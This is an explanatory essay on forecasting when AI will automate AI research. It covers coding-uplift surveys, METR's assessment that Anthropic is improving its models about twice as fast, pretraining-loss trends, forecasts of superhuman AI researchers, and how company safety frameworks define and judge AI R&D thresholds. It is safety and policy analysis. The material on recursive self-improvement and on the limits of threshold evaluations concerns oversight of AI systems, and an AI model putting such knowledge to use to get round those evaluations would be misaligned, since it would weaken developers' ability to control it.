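The team decided it should have given superexponential growth more weight. If a task's length is the time it takes people, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so such an AI can exist only if growth speeds up at some point. The team also argues that very long tasks rely on many of the same skills, so an AI that can handle a 1,000-year task should find a 2,000-year one only slightly harder.

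The first argument is sound on that definition of task length, but it doesn't show when growth will speed up. The horizon could double at a constant rate until it reached a year, and only then start to double faster. Forecasts of AC depend on how the horizon grows before then, and METR's data have not settled that.

titotal and the team are closer on how to use such forecasts. The team says that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when advanced AI will arrive, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. titotal recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The team agrees, provided that those plans also allow for AI arriving soon. A model whose median moves by more than two years after corrections may still help with that kind of planning, though it is a poor reason to prefer 2027 to 2029.

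### Dating AC with uplift

In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extend than time horizons, "if only we had the data". By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had made it their favourite method, although the data were still limited. They think the level of uplift that corresponds to AC is clearer than the corresponding time horizon.

The simple version of the method tracks uplift minus 1. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting 1 leaves only the gain. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2x in August 2026, that the gain doubles every five months and that AC corresponds to 20x. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

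log₂(19 / 1) = 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months = 21 months

That puts AC in May 2028. Before then, uplift would reach 3x in January 2027, 5x in June and 9x in November. If researchers could measure uplift well, they could check the forecast long before AC arrived.

The result depends heavily on the starting value for uplift. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as roughly the lowest plausible figure, and Anthropic's employees reported 4x in April 2026.

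| Uplift in August 2026 | Gain doubles every | Uplift at AC | Time to AC | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |

The last row uses the median from the group's full model. Kokotajlo chose a lower figure because the full model doesn't include the possibility that AI is useful even when it does some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

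The definition of AC doesn't imply an uplift of 20x. If AI alone were as productive as the engineers alone, and their output added up, using both would give an uplift of only 2x. The higher figure makes sense if AI becomes extremely fast at most coding tasks before it can do the last few. Engineers who only have to do the last 5% of the work can be 20 times faster, and AC arrives when AI can do that part too. It is plausible that AI will learn to do things in this order, but it is an assumption.

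### Dating AC with revenue

The third method assumes that customers pay more for AI as it becomes more capable. Lifland and colleagues relate the leading AI developer's revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the score. They extend this relationship and guess how much revenue the leader would have when AC arrives.

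That guess is hard to justify, but it matters less because the team expected revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth, tripling the revenue required for AC would delay the forecast date by only about seven months. A bigger problem is that revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. A company that kept its best coders for itself could reach AC without earning anything from them.

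Lifland and colleagues were surprised that all three methods gave similar dates, and found this somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were more independent, but the same few people chose the estimates for each, and all three feed into the same model. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's results. Their own median dates for AC still ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. In November they moved their focus from AC to the automation of research as a whole.

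### Why estimates of uplift differ so much

The low estimates of uplift come from METR's experiments with experienced open-source programmers. In the first, in early 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). METR started a second experiment that August with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The 57 programmers listed more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

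This time AI seemed to help. Returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI and new ones took 4% less, which are uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x. But both confidence intervals included zero effect.

METR warned that the second experiment was unreliable and probably underestimated uplift. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

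Leaving out a few tasks like that can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up, and one 20-hour task that it cuts to two hours. All the work takes 40 hours without AI and 22 with it, an uplift of 1.8x. If the programmer leaves out the long task, the experiment finds no uplift.

METR's pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 may also have discouraged people. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. The tools have improved a great deal since then, which makes 1.04x a very cautious estimate for August 2026.

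The high estimates come from Anthropic's surveys of its own staff. In November 2025, as wunan discussed on LessWrong, power users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x. In April 2026, the geometric mean in an internal survey was 4x. These people use the newest models constantly and do work that suits the models, so they may well gain more than open-source volunteers. They may also overestimate their gains, as programmers systematically did in METR's first experiment. In November, Lifland and colleagues cautioned that self-reported uplift may be too optimistic.

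Kokotajlo argues that even if Anthropic's staff exaggerate their uplift, their answers can show how fast it is growing. Their reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The team lengthened the doubling time estimate to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth.

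This works if people exaggerate the gain by the same factor each time, but not if they exaggerate the whole uplift by the same factor. The trend starts so close to 1x that it depends heavily on the accuracy of its first point. If the true uplifts were 20% lower than reported, AI would have been no help in the first survey, and the doubling time would be meaningless.

People may also mean different things by uplift. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (how much less time tasks take) and value (how much more useful work people get done). Suppose an engineer uses AI to make ten charts in an hour, and each would have taken an hour by hand. That is a tenfold gain in speed, but if only two of the charts were worth making, AI saved the engineer one hour rather than nine.

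METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. Its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave people eight hours to speed up a program for training an AI model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8x. This is uplift over an older model, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 4x. By repeating the test with each new model, METR could track the growth in uplift without relying on people's impressions, though it would still have to choose tasks that resemble real research.

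### From faster coding to more finished work

Even a perfect measure of coding uplift would not show how much more a company gets done. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the amount of software the firms produced did not rise as much. When firms used AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which colleagues check changes before accepting them. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

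Researchers at AI companies face a similar problem, since they also plan experiments and interpret results. In July, METR (2026) used a standard formula from economics to relate coding uplift to researchers' overall output:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here U is the uplift to the researcher's total output, β is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI, g is the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and σ describes how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. At σ = 0 it can't, so a researcher needs both in fixed proportions. METR didn't know the right value of σ for AI research and tried a range.

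For a researcher who used to spend half the time coding, the formula gives:

| Value of σ | Overall uplift if coding is 4x faster | Overall uplift if coding is 20x faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6x | 1.9x |
| 1 | 2x | 4.5x |
| 2 | 2.5x | 10.5x |

If σ is close to zero, the 20x coding uplift that Kokotajlo associates with AC would almost double this researcher's output. If σ is 2, output would rise more than tenfold. Two people who agree on when AC will arrive and how much it will speed up coding could therefore still expect very different effects on AI research.

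## Automated AI research: replacing researchers or speeding up progress

People who say that AI is automating AI research may mean that it can do researchers' jobs, that it helps researchers get more done, or that AI is improving faster as a result. Forecasters have a separate term for each:

- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) exists when a company would prefer AI researchers, working alone, to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
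- *Labour uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up researchers' work as a whole, including thinking and planning as well as coding.
- The *pace of progress* is how fast AI capabilities improve, compared with a stated earlier period and on a stated measure.

Any of these can change without the others:

| Case | SAR? | Labour uplift | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes every researcher five times faster but can't finish a project alone | No | 5x | Faster |
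| A company doubles the number of chips it uses for experiments | No | None | Faster |
| AI researchers beat the world's best human team, but the company stops training new models | Yes | Very high | Close to zero |

The second case, in which progress speeds up without any contribution from AI, causes the most trouble in practice. Anyone who credits AI with faster progress has to rule out other causes.

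### AI that could replace researchers

The AI Futures Project defines SAR, like the Automated Coder (AC), by a choice between two teams. But for SAR, the AI must beat the best researchers in the world rather than match a company's own engineers. No company employs all of those researchers, let alone has them work without AI, so observers would have to imagine the human team. As with AC, people could still be useful after SAR arrives.

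Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecasts a different event. In May, he gave a 60% or higher chance that AI research with no human involvement would happen by the end of 2028, meaning that an AI could plausibly build its own successor (*Import AI 455*, 2026). This definition doesn't include speed, so an AI that took five years to build a successor that Anthropic's staff could build in six months would meet it while being nowhere near SAR. A SAR would almost certainly meet Clark's standard, because human teams already build new models and a SAR is better than the best of them. So anyone who expects SAR in 2027 should expect Clark's event by then too.

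In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had the goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and warned that it might fail completely. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the automated researcher as a system that could complete larger research projects on its own.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built the intern, a system for well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI both wrote this definition and judged whether it had met it. Its researchers certainly use the agents a lot. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, read OpenAI's published chart as showing that a researcher at the 90th percentile was using $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August, double the figure from five weeks earlier. (dprkay suspects that the real cost to OpenAI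 is about a tenth of that.)

We can't infer from heavy use how much faster the researchers work. The intern goal is about which tasks AI can do, so OpenAI could meet it with a labour uplift of 1.2x or 12x. The goal for 2028 is closer to SAR, but it doesn't require AI to outperform a human team. A system that finished large projects alone, but more slowly and less well than OpenAI's best people, would seem to qualify.

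### How much labour a faster pace takes

"Four times as productive" can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, defines a company's uplift from AI as 4x if the company would be indifferent between its present situation and one where its technical staff had no access to AI but could work four hours for every hour that passed. Such an uplift is worth more than having four times as many staff, because extra people duplicate work and wait for one another. Cotra compares it to a researcher inside a time warp who experiences ten days for each day outside.

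Even on this demanding definition, pace rises more slowly than labour uplift, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A simple model gives the two equal weight:

pace = labour^0.5 × computing power^0.5

Pace, labour and computing power are all multiples of what they would have been without AI. If AI doesn't affect computing power, pace is the square root of labour. For AI to raise the pace to 1.7x, labour must rise to 1.7², or about 2.9x. Greenblatt gives labour slightly more weight, with an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5, which lowers the required labour to 2.6x.

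Cotra argues that the requirement is higher, because better research methods are only one source of progress. Companies also train each new model with more computing power, and AI researchers don't speed that up. If better methods normally account for half of progress, doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve three times as fast (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2). If they account for two-thirds, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast. The square-root rule then applies to these larger numbers.

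| Overall pace | Labour uplift if pace is simply the square root of labour | If methods are two-thirds of progress | If methods are half of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.7x | 2.1x | 2.6x |
| 1.7x | 2.9x | 4.2x | 5.8x |
| 2x | 4x | 6.3x | 9x |

Cotra herself estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take a 4x to 9x uplift from AI. She then raises the estimate to perhaps 10x, because a faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner. Companies used to make up for ideas getting harder to find by hiring, but they are still hiring at about the old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing to maintain the doubled pace.

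Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12x from their internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to 10x. The match isn't strong evidence, since she says the true requirement could be substantially higher or lower, and staff are poor judges of their own uplift. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey about model use and thought it provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. When Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4x in the spring, Greenblatt thought even that was very unlikely.

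### What eight times as much code implies

Another way to estimate labour uplift is to measure what researchers produce. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. It warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

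Thomas Kwa of METR asked what the figure would imply if the new code were as good as the old. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI doesn't help with the other half, and that they divide their time to get the most research done. He used METR's formula from July, in which σ describes how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work.

| Value of σ | How much faster AI makes coding | Time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
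|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.7x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.8x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.9x |

Labour uplift hardly changes from row to row, although σ affects it enormously when you know only how much faster coding has become. If extra code is of little use without other work, researchers will stop writing it and do something else, so they would produce eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast. If extra code is very useful, they will spend most of their time writing it, and a much smaller gain in speed is enough to produce eight times as much.

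The weak point is the assumption that the code is equally good. In METR's experiment in early 2025, programmers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is 4.4x and labour uplift is 2.1x. People also ask AI for charts and tools they would never have bothered to write themselves. A colleague of Kwa's suggested that the code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that half of it might be nearly worthless, which would reduce labour uplift to about 1.6x.

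Kwa's central estimate was an uplift of about 2.5x from coding agents alone, well short of 12x, though others at METR disagreed. Part of the difference may be real growth since the spring, and part may be AI's help with work other than coding, which Kwa left out. An uplift of 2.5x would raise the pace of progress to 1.6x by the simple square-root rule, or to 1.3x–1.4x if better methods account for only half to two-thirds of progress.

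### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the pace of AI progress more directly by working inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. METR is a non-profit that depends on donations (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026).

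METR published its findings on 5 November. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet, the score of Anthropic's best models used to rise by about 15 points a year and has risen by about 29 a year since October 2025. METR's estimates of the speed-up were:

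| Analysis | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9x (95% confidence interval: 1.5–2.8x) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other developers may tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

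METR also guesses that AI is causing most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but stresses that this is very uncertain. It thinks other factors probably mattered when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. It is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute.

Outsiders can check very little of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be read in more than one way. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

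The 1.9x estimate is therefore much better supported in public than the 80%. Readers can look at the benchmark scores and argue about where to draw the lines, but for AI's share they mostly have to trust METR's judgement. METR gave reasons for some caution about that too. One member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could cost it access to companies in future. (A colleague without the conflict reviewed that member's work.)

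The result was higher than several informed people had expected. Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's internal models make it much harder to believe that there was a single jump, when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, and no other change in the rate. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at the company's public models could have seen that pattern.

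### Other explanations for the acceleration

A one-off jump may still be part of the explanation. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a line 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep as the old one, and the new line fitted the data quite well. The distinction matters for forecasting because the gain from a jump doesn't grow each year as the gain from a steeper line does.

Hiring may also have helped. METR quoted eleven Anthropic researchers, and dprkay found that two of them gave hiring some of the credit. One ranked it first among the causes, and the other put it in the top two. Another researcher's favoured explanation appears in the public version only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

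*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts by the blogger nostalgebraist, responds to METR's findings by suggesting that Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. ECI scores for OpenAI's models also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's scores did not start rising faster until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and nobody credited OpenAI's speedup to AI agents, which weren't good enough at the time.

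This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4x when it includes other developers. The next year should help distinguish between the explanations. OpenAI's scores rose along a fairly straight line after its change in 2024, so if Anthropic is following the same pattern, its scores should keep rising by about 29 points a year. If AI is doing more and more of the research, Anthropic's scores should start rising faster again.

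Computing power for experiments is another candidate. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but companies also use a lot of computing power to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI lets researchers think of more experiments, a sensible company will buy the chips to run them. He uses Greenblatt's model, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. If both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the extra progress. 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's own share is below half.

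The distinction matters for a forecast even if AI caused the whole increase, in the sense that the company would not have bought the extra chips without it. AI that works faster costs a company little, but chips are scarce and expensive, so progress that depends on buying more of them is harder to sustain. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, instead thinks that growth in computing power has not sped up and that labour alone has roughly doubled the pace. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing how much computing power Anthropic uses for experiments.

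### Pace on another measure

Benchmarks are not the only way to measure pace, and another measure gives a very different answer. Before a language model learns to follow instructions, its developer trains it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. This stage is called *pretraining*, and the *pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts:

loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

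A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. At 60%, the loss would be 0.51. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity.

In November, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Pachocki hoped other companies would do the same, so they could compare models and agree on safety measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that the urgency of shared standards outweighed the disadvantage of giving competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

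*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. This means the typical probability that the models gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

| Measure | Whose models | Earlier period | Speed-up |
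|---|---|---|---|
| AECI | Anthropic's | March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9x |
| AECI | All developers' | March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.4x |
| Pretraining loss | OpenAI's | 2022 to 2025 | 7x |

The comparison doesn't show that OpenAI is speeding up more than Anthropic, because loss and benchmark scores can't be converted into each other at a fixed rate, and loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, which would suggest no progress between them, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

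A model's loss can also fall suddenly when research hasn't sped up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss has a mostly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If researchers make steady progress but the company can't use their work until it solves some other problem, the loss will barely move for two years and then drop quickly. The average pace over the whole period might not have changed.

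gw does not claim that this is definitely what happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat. It can also be partly right, since AI may have helped OpenAI to solve the problem or to make use of the delayed research afterwards.

Anthropic followed with its own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He repeats, however, that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning. Measuring how fast AI is improving therefore requires both loss and a measure that includes the effects of reinforcement learning, and a company could appear to improve quickly by one measure but slowly by the other.

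### From METR's estimate to a date for SAR

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues used it to revise their forecasts. They first worked out how much AI was speeding up progress. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace due to AI is:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Using METR's rounder figure of 2x gives 1.8. Dividing the increase multiplicatively instead of additively gives 1.9^0.8 = 1.67, or 2^0.8 = 1.74 with the 2x figure. Lifland and colleagues' figure is 1.7x, which they say is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

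The choice of arithmetic matters far less than the inputs:

| Overall speed-up | AI's share of the increase | Pace due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9x | 80% | 1.7x |
| 1.9x | 44% (Tadepalli's argument) | 1.4x |
| 1.4x (all developers) | 80% | 1.3x |
| 3x (METR's high case) | 80% | 2.6x |

Lifland and colleagues then dated SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Their own model, keeping only simulated futures that match a 1.7x pace due to AI in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
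| Extending the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift from each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

The straight-line methods are cautious in assuming that AI won't speed up research any further, since it presumably would as it improved. Davidson's model instead assumes that improvements in software alone can keep accelerating, and it gives superintelligence in about a year. The date based on self-reported uplift may be too early if Anthropic's staff exaggerate, or too late if uplift grows faster than exponentially.

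The earliest date comes from the most elaborate method. The group's model simulates many possible futures, each with different assumptions about factors such as how hard research is to automate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7x in November. To match METR's estimate, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures with at least that speedup in November and looked at when SAR arrived in them. SAR arrived later when they also required the futures to match an estimated speedup of 1.2x in May.

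Filtering like this is right if the model is sound and the world has turned out to be one of its unlikely cases. But such a surprising result is also a reason to suspect the model, and the few futures left after filtering may match November's figure for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations for their model's failure and could not reach a strong conclusion about any of them.

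The six methods also overlap, since most of them use Anthropic's data, METR's estimate or both. If the acceleration at Anthropic is mainly a late benefit from reinforcement learning, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. The wide agreement on 2027 is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent.

Still, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues all now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, they thought this much less likely, and even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, gave only even odds of SAR before 2029. They now also give a 35–65% chance that *top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028.

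The condition about a slowdown could well matter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to improve AI more slowly. If companies slowed down and SAR did not arrive in 2027, the forecast would not have been wrong.

METR's evidence is not enough to support the forecast for TED-AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI research will be automated, but think something else, such as a lack of data from other fields, will then hold AI back.

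### Research taste

Whether SAR arrives in 2027 depends heavily on *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments and directions to pursue. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and five of them lead to an improvement. Once the chips are fully used, AI that writes code instantly doesn't help much, but AI that chooses experiments well enough for ten to succeed doubles the rate of improvement. In the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), automating research taste is the stage after automating coding.

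There is little direct evidence that AI has good research taste. In April, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement. METR found in October that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. Models have also done badly on METR's own tasks that need judgement, such as designing evaluations.

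METR's finding is some evidence against the February 2027 date. In the futures that Lifland and colleagues kept, AI's research taste in September 2026 typically matched that of a median researcher. One might expect an AI with that much taste, and the ability to write code far faster than people, to have made at least one important discovery by itself. But median researchers may rarely make highly significant contributions, so the finding doesn't rule out AI having that much taste. The straight-line method starts from a lower level of taste, which is one reason its date is five to seven months later.

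Taste is hard to measure because teams rarely learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently. A fair test might give an AI and a group of researchers the same 50 proposals, ask each to choose the best five, and then run all 50. That would be expensive if the experiments were large, and small ones may mislead because some ideas only work at scale. The test would also measure only how well the AI chooses between other people's ideas, while a SAR would have to come up with better ones.

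## What happened when companies had to judge whether a threshold was reached

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are voluntary rules about the safeguards they will adopt as their models improve. These frameworks include thresholds for AI that automates AI research, similar to the milestones whose dates forecasters try to predict. A company with a new model has to decide whether the model has reached the threshold, while a forecaster can leave borderline cases for later.

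### What the thresholds require

In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model reaches the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it can fully automate the work of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The higher level, AI R&D-5, requires *effective compute* to grow as much in one year as it would have in two at the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. Effective compute is a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra chips.

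Anthropic estimated that average by multiplying three yearly growth rates:

4.2 (computing power) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (improvements after the main training) ≈ 35

Two years of progress in one year would therefore mean growth of 35², or roughly 1,000x. But the figure of 3 was an informal estimate, and if the true figure were 1.5, the threshold would be only about 310x.

The wording changed twice more in 2026:

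| Version | What counts | Wording open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025, AI R&D-4 | AI can do all the work of an entry-level researcher | "Fully automate", since new researchers learn and soon do harder work |
| May 2025, AI R&D-5 | Two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year | The average, which is a rough estimate |
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | "Progress", which could mean capabilities or researchers' productivity |
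| July 2026, first condition | AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | "Fully substitute", if people would still add something |
| July 2026, second condition | AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research | "Substantially attributable", and the choice of baseline |

The February version comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0. In April, after readers pointed out the ambiguity, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. It called this a minor update, but the two readings set very different thresholds. Staff surveyed about Claude Opus 4.6 that winter reported a median productivity gain of 100%, or 2x. If "progress" meant productivity, the model had already reached the threshold by their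 account. Doubling the pace of AI progress would take a much larger productivity gain, perhaps 4x to 9x by Cotra's estimate.

Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), either of two conditions is enough to meet the threshold. The second requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. In Anthropic's example, the baseline is 9x growth in effective compute a year, so doubling the pace would mean 81x growth a year.

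The choice of baseline can determine whether the threshold is met. If effective compute grew 100x in a year, that would be 2.1 years of progress at a baseline of 9x a year, which would meet the threshold, but only 1.3 years at 35x, which would fall well short.

Other companies have chosen different baselines. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 makes its comparisons with 2024. A model reaches its "High" level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches the "Critical" level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. How much an assistant helps depends on the researcher, so it is hard to tell exactly when a model has reached the "High" level.

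Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 gives a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration. A separate level covers AI that can fully automate the work of "any team" of Google's AI researchers at comparable cost. "Any team" could mean every team or just one, and AI might be able to replace a team that tunes chips years before one that invents new training methods.

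### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic originally planned to commit to adopting specific safeguards if a model gained specific capabilities. When it announced the February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that capability levels set in advance had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but tests could not show whether they had passed it. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its uncertainty about whether a model had reached one weakened the case for action.

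Anthropic changed its policy partly because of this ambiguity, but also because it thought that governments were moving slowly on AI safety and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Under the old policy, the AI R&D-5 threshold required security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model. That level of security is now mainly a recommendation for the whole industry. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, says in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's own commitment at the automated research threshold is to pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap.

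A company that finds a threshold hard to judge can write a clearer one or make less depend on it. Anthropic did some of both.

### Judging Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, when the 2025 thresholds still applied. Its staff tested the model, a separate internal team criticised their findings, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decided whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher.

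The automated tests were no longer much help. Anthropic reported these results in the system card, a document about a model's abilities and safety that accompanies its release:

| Test | Anthropic's bar | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code for AI chips | 100x | 190x at best, or 427x with experimental software around the model |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4x | 34x |
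| Scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Writing a compiler for an unusual language (complex tests) | 90% | 66% |
| Fixing real software bugs that take over an hour | 22.5 of 45 | 21.2 of 45 |

Most of these tests can only show that a model hasn't reached the threshold. A model that fails small research projects can't replace a researcher, but one that passes them might still be unable to plan a week of its own work. Once Opus 4.6 had passed most of the tests, they gave Anthropic little evidence about whether it had reached the threshold.

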